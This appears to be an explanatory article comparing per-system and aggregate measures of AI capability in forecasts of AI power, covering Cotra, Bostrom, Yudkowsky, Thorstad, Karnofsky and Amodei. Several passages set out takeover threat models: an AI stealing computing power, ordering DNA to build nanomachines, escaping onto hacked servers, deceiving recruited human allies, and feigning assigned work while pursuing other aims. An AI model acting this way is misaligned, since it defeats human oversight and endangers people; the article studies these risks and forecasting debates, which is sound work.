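# Forecasting AI power: comparing one system with one person, or all AI with all of humanity

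## What the two comparisons measure

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) give a date when AI will overtake people, then describe what happens to human power afterwards. "Overtake" can mean different things. A per-system comparison measures the ability of one AI system against that of one person or a stated group of people. An aggregate comparison measures the combined work or power of all running AI against that of all humanity. The two can give very different results. Because an AI model is software, its owner can run many copies, or instances, of it at once, and millions of instances of a modest model may do more work in total than a far more capable model that few people can afford. Some writers reject both comparisons. They hold the mixed-organisation view, which is that firms, states and other groups containing both people and AI hold power, so "AI" and "humanity" are not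 two sides.

Forecast dates depend heavily on the choice of measure. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast of how long it will take.

### Forecasts with two dates

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", or in 2027 at the latest, and that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031 (NDTV, *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*, 2026). The Forum's own accounts differ slightly on the later date. Its live blog has 2030 (World Economic Forum, 2026), while *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* has "within five years" (Akram, 2026).

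Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi the following month. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that by the end of 2028, "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside ..." than outside them. Outlook Business reported the same forecast and Altman's remark that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* (Sharma, 2026) also includes a caveat: "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration."

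Altman expects data centres to hold most of the world's intellectual capacity at about the same time as a very able single system appears, while Musk leaves roughly four years between one system passing one person and AI passing all of humanity. They may disagree less than this suggests, because neither defined the quantity being compared. "Intellectual capacity" could mean what machines and brains could do if fully occupied, or what they actually do. Sleeping people and idle servers count only under the first reading.

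Musk's dates deserve little weight as predictions. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), by the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes a forecast from April 2024. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and the total "sentient compute" of AI to exceed that of all humans in five years. Marcus judges that the first part did not come true. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His date for AI passing all of humanity has slipped as well. In January 2026 he still put it five years away. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI would pass humanity's total intelligence in about five years, according to *Elon Musk* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. He was then counting knowledge, behaviour and culture, whereas the 2024 forecast counted computing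 hardware.

Specialists can also give answers to the two questions that seem to conflict. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Cotra described a panel of ten people, seven of whom expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. Eight of the ten, not including Cotra, expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, so at least five must have held both opinions. This puzzled Cotra, because she took AGI to mean AI that can do everything the best human experts can do. But the two opinions are compatible in principle, because what a system can do doesn't determine how many instances will run, what they will cost, or who will be allowed to use them for what.

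### Three pairings

"Smarter than humans" can refer to any of three comparisons: one AI system with one person, one AI system with all people (or a large group of them), and all AI systems with all people. The first two are per-system comparisons and the third is the aggregate comparison. Musk's first Davos forecast compares one system with one person. His second could be either of the others, because "AI" may mean a particular system or all of them. The 2024 wording refers to the "total amount" of compute, which suggests a comparison of all AI systems with all people.

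The oldest well-known definition compares one machine with one person. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He did not specify how many such machines exist, and his argument did not require it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses the cleverest designer could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

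The more recent *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. This is harder than outperforming any one person, because different people are best at different tasks. The forecast also describes an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the top human in the field, works faster, and costs little enough that its owner can run many copies. The cost condition adds the number of copies to what is otherwise a comparison between individuals.

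In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Because "systems" and "humans" are both plural, the definition could compare one system with one worker in each job, or AI's output with the whole workforce's. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and others disputed this.

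Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) are more explicit about which humans AI is compared with. Their paper, *From AGI to ASI*, defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but lack generality. ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The standard for a group, which real institutions seldom come near, is the best that a large, well-coordinated set of people drawn from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size.

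A bar of this kind is hard to fix because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match ASI on any task by building ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the humans to the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. They compare the AI system with tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. If the group numbered 20,000, that would be 200,000 expert-years. The AI system must reliably do better than the group and should also take less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, which means a year at most.

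They also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decline to use it, partly because the name could mislead readers. Even if people could add no useful thinking to such a system, they would still have to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind allow that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. If "one system" can mean every running copy of a model, then comparing one system with all of humanity comes close to comparing all AI with all of humanity, and the difference between the two comparisons depends on where one system ends. The background measure Genewein and colleagues use, the Legg-Hutter score, is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on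 simpler ones. The score does not settle where one system ends, because a second copy of a model can raise it only if the two copies count as a single agent.

### The removal test

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes estimating how far output in a sector of the economy would fall if humans could do none of the work, and how far it would fall if the humans stayed and the machines were removed instead. This removal test doesn't require scoring intelligence. It is an aggregate comparison within one sector, since it compares all the machines there with all the people there.

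Let Y be output when humans and AI both work, Y(AI) the output of AI alone, and Y(H) the output of humans alone. The share of output lost is 1 − Y(AI)/Y if humans are removed and 1 − Y(H)/Y if AI is removed.

Cotra calls the first milestone adequacy. A sector reaches it when removing humans would first reduce output by less than 100%, that is, when Y(AI) rises above zero. No major sector has ever reached it. Farming has far more machinery than it had in the year 1000, but if people stopped farming, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve, just as they would have then. Adequacy is a low bar in one way, because machines would meet it even if they worked at a small fraction of the former pace.

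A sector reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the humans. Both losses have the same denominator, so parity means that Y(AI) exceeds Y(H): AI alone would produce more than humans alone. Parity cannot come before adequacy, because until then removing the humans causes a 100% loss, and removing the AI cannot cause a larger one. When a sector first reached parity, people would probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks, and removing them would still reduce output.

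At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left, so Y(AI) exceeds Y. Chess has already reached this point. A human paired with a chess engine can draw against another engine by always playing its moves, but the human contributes nothing and costs money, so computers alone would win more games per dollar.

The two losses are shares of the work only if Y equals Y(AI) + Y(H), with each side producing its own separate portion. In that case, if removing humans reduced output by 70%, AI would be responsible for the other 30%. But humans and machines usually complement each other, so the losses can add up to more than 100%. On Cotra's figures, a modern farm would lose 100% of its output without people and well over 90% without machines, a total of more than 190%. The sum can also be less than 100%. For example, if either of two crews could bring in nearly the whole harvest alone, removing one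 of them would reduce the harvest very little.

The test puts several other definitions on one scale. Earlier in 2026, Cotra had defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls this threshold arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. DeepMind's "human obsolescence" corresponds to a slowdown of about zero, just short of supremacy, although it concerns a system's general ability and Cotra's test concerns a sector's output.

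Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest, which gives six milestones. The first sector is AI research. In 2026 she thought it had not reached adequacy, because if giant teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, they would probably get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure, since tens of thousands of agents writing very bad code might still advance the field a little over years. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year, which puts them at about 2028, 2030 and 2031. At parity, she argues, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of today's thousands, and she expects supremacy to follow so soon because they would speed up progress.

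The second sector is AI production, which for Cotra covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories, the makers of the factory equipment, and power plants. In her argument, the systems produced by automated research would learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, and those skills would include mining, electrical engineering and operating robots. Adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machinery for it to operate. Because production requires so many physical skills, she argues that supremacy there would extend to practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could check. The weakest step is the claim that AI would learn physical skills from little data, since the systems that would do this do not yet exist. In Cotra and Lee's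 *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI able to maintain and expand itself without people will ever arrive, while Cotra thinks it nearly imminent.

Cotra acknowledges that the first milestone in the removal test, adequacy, could pass unnoticed because nobody would hand research over to AI when it could barely do the work. The result of the test also depends on how long the remaining side has to adjust. Agents that are stuck after three weeks might find a way around the obstacle within three years.

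### Adding up the work

A forecaster who wants a total for all AI, and not the effect of removing it, needs a rule for adding. The basic identity is:

aggregate work = instances × hours × speed × quality

with the sum running only over tasks that the system can do. Hours are the hours each instance runs. Speed is how fast it works relative to a human worker, and quality is the value of a finished piece of work relative to a human's. Musk used a simpler form of this at Davos, where, as Akram reports, he suggested that economic output could be calculated as the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots.

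Dividing the total by a full-time worker's year gives worker-equivalents by output. If the calculation leaves out speed and quality, it gives worker-equivalents by hours, which can be very different.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, match three of the factors. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system, including human organisations. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. In the identity, the three are interchangeable ways of raising the total. Bostrom thought that any of them could in time build the other two, but that quality superintelligence could probably solve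 problems directly that speed or numbers alone could not.

The following figures are invented, and compare a strong model that runs rarely with a weaker one that runs almost everywhere.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hours per instance per year | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Speed (human worker = 1) | 10 | 5 |
| Quality (human worker = 1) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Work per year, in human working hours | 60 million | 10 billion |
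| Worker-equivalents by output (2,000-hour year) | 30,000 | 5,000,000 |

An hour of the stronger model's work is worth twelve hours of the weaker one's, so the stronger model is far ahead in a per-system comparison. But the weaker model does about 167 times as much work in total. Counting hours alone, the ratio is 2,000 to 1, because the weaker model supplies 2 million worker-equivalents to the stronger model's 1,000.

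The restriction to feasible tasks can undo much of this. Suppose a large project has ten parts, each needing the same amount of labour, and the stronger model can do all ten while the weaker one can do only eight. Working alone, the stronger model has to spread its 30,000 worker-equivalents over ten parts. If the weaker model takes over the eight it can do, the stronger one can concentrate on the other two, and the project goes five times as fast. Adding another million or billion instances of the weaker model would keep raising the aggregate figure but would not make the project go any faster.

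Quality raises a similar problem. The identity treats two pieces of half-quality work as equal to one good piece. That may be fair for routine correspondence, but it is wrong for a mathematical proof, where even many attempts are worth nothing unless one works and someone can identify it. The sum has to exclude such tasks for any system that falls below the necessary standard.

The factors also draw on the same limited computing power, which can go into larger models, longer reasoning on each problem, or more instances. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, and that adversarial work such as cyber-defence may require the most advanced ones. An increase in quality may therefore reduce the number of instances the world can run, and estimates of that number are much disputed.

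Forecasters use these measures to predict several outcomes. One is AI's share of the economy, whose size depends on whether one counts tasks, working hours, income or ownership. Another is a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for a company, a state or an AI system to dominate the rest of the world. A third is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do, whether this happens suddenly or gradually.

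## The case that the ability of the best single system decides

Some writers forecast AI's effect on power from the ability of the best system, and treat the total amount of AI as secondary. They reason that a system far more capable than any person could do things that no number of weaker systems or people could. Nick Bostrom gave this view its best-known philosophical defence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold a more pessimistic version.

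In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He also doubts that people are near the top of the range of possible minds. He describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", which filled that niche because they got there first.

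Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that if developers build superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay whose title uses the book's initials, quotes the book's definition of superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost all kinds of prediction and steering. That definition compares one mind with one person, but the forecast is about everyone on Earth, so the argument needs several more steps to connect the two.

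### How one system could overtake everyone

The argument starts from the claim that better thinking can solve some problems that more thinkers cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, explains this by comparing people with other animals, or people who have a certain mental capacity with people who lack it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, however many of them there were and however long they had, even if they could pass skills directly from one brain to another.

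An AI that sees options nobody else sees may not need to own much at the start. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI improves its own code, then buys or steals computing power on other people's servers. Once it can work out how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours. It uses the molecules to build tiny machines, which then build faster processors. The servers and laboratories already exist, and the AI contributes the knowledge of what to order.

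Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology to follow very soon if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction. In 2020 AlphaFold, a DeepMind system built for that one task, predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments do, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This suggests that getting from a scientific insight to physical power takes more steps than Yudkowsky described, though it doesn't refute his scenario, in which a far more general system uses the predictions.

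Yudkowsky also has a broader argument that doesn't depend on proteins. Some of the opportunities in physics and technology that people don't know about are good and some are bad, but a very able agent would look for the good ones and ignore the rest. Human ignorance is therefore a reason to expect more from such an agent, and any limit that people predict for its abilities is unreliable. Yudkowsky admits that this argument seems impossible to defeat, and that an argument nobody could defeat would hold whatever the facts were. It is a good reason for caution, but nobody can derive a probability or a date from it.

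The next claim, from I. J. Good, is that better systems can design better systems. Yudkowsky asks how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself, and illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies out when k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is below 1, and grows when k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

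For AI, a k below 1 would mean that each improvement leads to a smaller one, until progress stops. If k were slightly above 1, AI would speed up growth roughly as earlier technologies have. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1 and the delays to be short, because an AI could rewrite its own software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Having to wait for factories or laboratory equipment would slow it down, as the delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's reactor.

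When ability grows fast, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability. Suppose one project is seven days ahead of its nearest rival. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is less than 1% more capable, but if it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. Yudkowsky thinks the leader could then shut down its competitors or restrict their growth.

This last step also requires that rivals cannot copy the leader. In Yudkowsky's most extreme version, there are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their designs differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with him, expects improvements to spread through trade and copying. Yudkowsky thought the single-project outcome was more likely but not certain. He acknowledged that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared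 their code openly, and said that this had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds the condition that self-improvement must be the fastest route to better AI. If the rest of the world's research improves AI faster than any one system can improve itself, a project that relies on its own system will fall behind.

### Humans and other apes

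The main historical evidence for the view is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has largely the same parts, yet humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky also uses the fossil record to argue that improvements in intelligence did not become steadily harder to make. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, but they grew. Yudkowsky concedes that this gives almost no numerical estimate of the returns to a larger brain.

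Katja Grace disputes the lesson people draw from the comparison in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay on the argument that AI threatens human existence. She writes that humans became powerful mainly by sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Exceptional intelligence makes much less difference within one society, since geniuses today live much like other people.

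If that is right, we should not expect a system somewhat smarter than a person to match what a society does. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, worked on it. Grace thinks that people who imagine one slightly superhuman AI inventing better weapons than such a project are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She also points out that a person's power depends on jobs, rights and the trust of others, which people could withhold from an AI. If an AI's owners keep what it earns, its work may not give the AI any power.

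Yudkowsky had considered the cultural explanation nine years earlier. He argued that culture and individual ability depend on each other, since a species has to be able to understand an idea before it can pass it on. He also doubted that humans have already gained most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. People have to explain their ideas in speech and writing and train each newcomer for years, whereas an AI could copy a finished skill directly. If humans are only 1% of the way past the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate, much improvement remains possible.

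Grace accepts part of this. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, which would make their position stronger than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her objections or that slight changes to the argument avoid them. One possible change is to drop the claim about slightly superhuman systems and say only that some sufficiently able system could overpower everyone. The dispute is then about how quickly AI could close the gap that Grace puts at a factor of a hundred thousand, and whether people with improving tools of their own could keep up.

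Her objection is more damaging to the analogy with apes. Humans dominate gorillas as a large, organised population with thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and a naked, untaught person alone in a forest would not dominate them. The analogy therefore supports comparing all AI with all of humanity at least as strongly as it supports comparing one system with one person. Yudkowsky's reply strengthens that reading, because his example of what AI could gain from better communication is thousands of copies of Einstein who can read one another's minds.

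*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, written by an employee of the European AI Office in a personal capacity, imagines an AI about as clever as a bright human who works well in teams. Billions of copies running at a hundred times human speed would probably surpass humanity in science, economics and war, so the essay counts the collective as a superintelligence under MIRI's definition. No copy could take over the world alone. The author thinks such a collective would probably not kill everyone if its members watched one another, but agrees that developers are unlikely to stop there. The most efficient way to gain more ability will probably produce more unified minds, which may be more dangerous.

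### Chess against a crowd

Chess tests more directly whether numbers of people can replace ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a single game over the internet against a team called The World. Yudkowsky reports that more than fifty thousand people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, a fifth strong player advised it, and a majority vote decided each move. About five thousand people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

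The crowd played far better than its best individual members but still lost, even though its five thousand voters had, by Yudkowsky's rough count, ten thousand times as many synapses as Kasparov. Yudkowsky later added a correction that substantially weakens this evidence. Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, so he knew what his opponents were thinking without revealing his own thoughts.

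Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, did less well against a larger crowd, drawing a game with more than 143,000 people on Chess.com in April and May 2025. Each side had up to a day for a move, and the crowd played whichever move received the most votes. The pieces on the back row started in a shuffled order, which made memorised openings much less useful. The crowd forced the draw after thirty-two moves by repeating the position.

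Two games are too few to show that a crowd nearly three times as large did better because of its size. Computer help may also have affected the result, because by 2025 any voter with a phone could run a program that plays better than Carlsen, and an organiser cannot watch 143,000 people at home. Taken at face value, the two games suggest that a large crowd of mostly ordinary players can perform at about the level of the best human.

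Chess engines are well beyond that level. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, two years before he beat the crowd. Carlsen's highest official rating is 2882, while the best engines are rated around 3600 on computer rating lists. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points lower can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, so a player rated 700 points lower would score less than 2 out of 100. The human and computer lists use separate pools of players, so the true gap is uncertain, but a crowd playing at Carlsen's level would have almost no chance against the best engines.

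A bigger crowd would not help much. Voting on chess moves filters out individual blunders and lets everyone benefit from an idea that one member has found, but it cannot reliably select a move whose purpose nobody in the crowd understands. People can therefore use numbers to make up for only a small deficit in chess ability.

Chess also favours the abler player more than most contests do. Both sides start with equal pieces and make one move at a time, so a larger team cannot use its size to do several things at once, as it could in research, business or war. The games support the claim that some problems need better thinking, but they don't test whether a very able system could start with almost nothing and win.

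Yudkowsky thinks the total computation of all human brains greatly overstates what humanity can apply to any one problem, and so what a rival would need. Multiplying seven billion people by their neurons, connections and firing rates gives a total of about 10^26 operations a second. But most people are not scientists, few scientists work on the same question, and those who do must spend years learning what others already know.

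### Doubts about explosive growth

Whether an able system could go on to overtake everybody depends on how fast AI can improve itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for very fast growth lacks support. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

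Much of his criticism concerns a model from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Let I be the system's intelligence, with I = 1 when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined. Total effort is then proportional to 1 + I. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that progress gets easier as the system improves:

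dI/dt = c(1 + I)I

The constant c is set by assuming that outside effort alone would double the system's ability every eighteen months. Once the system also helps improve itself, its ability in the model doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite at eighteen months. Nobody expects infinite ability, but the model shows how sharply growth could accelerate.

The result depends almost entirely on recalcitrance. The table keeps the same starting point and the same c, and changes only that assumption.

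| Recalcitrance as AI improves | Time for intelligence to double | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | About 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | About 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes between seven and sixteen months in all three cases, so observers who saw it could not easily tell which case they were in.

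Bostrom bases his case for falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He supposes that the ability of AI doubled at a similar pace while effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad rejects both assumptions. Economists have found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the trend only by spending far more. The number of transistors also doesn't measure intelligence. It grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

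Thorstad also gives general reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest cannot be reduced, the algorithm can become only ten times faster. Energy, materials and the laws of physics also limit growth. Forecasters have wrongly extrapolated from fast growth before. A 1960 population model predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

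His argument that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance is weaker than it looks. One of his examples is chess ratings, which are logarithmic by design. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether that counts as slow growth in ability depends on the scale, and a forecaster interested in power should care mostly about who wins.

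Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains an answer to some of the other points. He expected gains to come mainly from better algorithms and existing computers, so he didn't rely on Moore's law. He also stressed that human researchers have never been able to improve their own brains, so past research shows what happens when the researchers' basic ability stays fixed. Thorstad's response to this kind of argument is that easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. Both can be right, because discoveries may get harder while the researcher gets better. The outcome depends on which happens faster. AI has improved quickly since Thorstad wrote, but developers have also spent much more on chips and staff, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show which is happening faster.

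Other defenders of rapid change make a smaller claim than the one Thorstad attacks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is twenty times the usual pace, which is far from infinite growth. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder modest advances beyond present knowledge. His critique is therefore stronger against the idea that a system will become thousands of times more intelligent than people within months than against the idea that a project will get far enough ahead of its rivals to matter. Such a lead may require a much smaller advance.

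### What the view predicts

If the best system decides, AI's share of tasks and income may stay small until late, because a system that can outthink everyone need not spend years selling its work before it gains power. A single project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, possibly while only days or months ahead of the others and before releasing its best model. Loss of control can be sudden, without a long period in which people see AI taking over the economy and have time to object. A forecaster who accepts this should follow the most capable systems in the laboratories and how quickly they improve themselves, and give less weight to revenue or the number of instances. All three predictions require each improvement to follow quickly from the last. If Thorstad's bottlenecks slow improvement, rivals and governments will have time to respond, and a lead in ability will be much less likely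 to decide the outcome by itself.

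## The case for counting all AI against all of humanity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if enough instances ran at once. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thought a superintelligent system might also do this, with new weapons or by manipulating people, as Bostrom had suggested.

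Karnofsky set aside the question of why AI systems would attack, and asked who would win if people kept building systems that coordinated against humanity. He compared these systems to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argued that anyone who would worry about those humans should worry about a similar number of AI systems without bodies.

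### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky took his numbers from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI system able to transform the economy. He supposed that around 2036 a company would train a system that could do more or less anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second:

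10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number running at once also depends on how quickly the hardware did the training. If it performed all 10^30 operations in 100 days, it could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

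Karnofsky regarded this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could also research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. If each had the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, together they might form a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

This is a historical estimate, and both of its inputs were very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy was a tenth of the central figure in Cotra's report, and his figure for training was ten times the report's central estimate of the computing power available in 2036. If each were wrong by a factor of ten in the direction that reduces the number of copies, the estimate would fall to about three million. That is still more than the number of people any company employs, but far fewer than the population of the world.

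### Whether people could switch it off

Karnofsky accepted that people could hinder hostile AI systems by turning off servers, but he thought a large population of such systems would find somewhere safe to run. They could recruit human allies by deception, threats or promises, and have these allies rent servers and buy property. They could also exploit security flaws in a company's own servers, so that they appeared to be doing their assigned work while doing something else. From a secure base they could make money, develop weapons and build robots.

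He gave little weight to the hope that competing companies and governments, each with its own AI, would keep one another in check. If the AI systems were willing to cooperate against people, he wrote, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

Keeping the number of instances small might not help either, because it would leave plenty of computing power unused. The researcher Carl Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could copy itself onto rented or hacked servers with little competition for them. By this argument, a forecaster should count the instances that the world's hardware could run as well as those it is running.

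A reader commenting on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* objected that companies would use AI to supervise their AI, and that systems with different owners would have no obvious way to trust each other. The reader added that most methods that would let them coordinate would also help their overseers. If AI systems plotted by email, for example, a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take effective supervision for granted, and that he had only asked whether AI could win if it tried.

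The other objection was that, before killing everyone, AI systems would need robots that could run a basic economy, because otherwise the power stations would stop and the servers would stop with them. The commenter guessed that this would take many thousands of human-shaped robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Someone else replied that the surviving AI systems could run on existing chips and scrap for decades before they had to make anything new. The dispute is about what Cotra calls adequacy, applied to the whole economy.

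The physical objection may only postpone the danger, since people are building robots. The coordination objection is more serious, because a billion instances that work for rival owners under different instructions are not allies, and Karnofsky's arithmetic doesn't show whether they would become allies.

### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known description of the idea, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Like Karnofsky, he assumed that the hardware used to train a model could run many copies of it. He expected millions of copies, based on the size of the computing clusters that companies planned for about 2027. He also expected each copy to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, because existing models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one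 in about twenty.

Amodei imagines fewer AI systems than Karnofsky does, but his are much faster and cleverer. One million instances at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people, and this doesn't account for the quality of the thinking. Amodei is therefore making claims about both the number of systems and how able each one is, and he could be wrong about either.

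In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei used the same image to describe a threat. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten cognitive actions in the time anyone else took one. He then considered what a national security adviser should worry about, including whether the country was hostile and whether an existing power could use it to dominate the rest of the world.

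At ten times human speed, 50 million geniuses would think as much as 500 million people. But a country usually has a government and some common interests, while instances of a commercial model work for many customers. Comparing them to a country therefore means assuming much of the coordination that Karnofsky's critics doubt.

### Counting workers by tokens

More recent estimates start from real hardware and use. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks AI could already do. It counted tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word.

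Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first used computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for AI hardware, and used about 44% of that capacity to run models, enough for around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which implied 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate used the number of ChatGPT messages, about 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens each, they made 16 trillion tokens, and software that connected directly to the models added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

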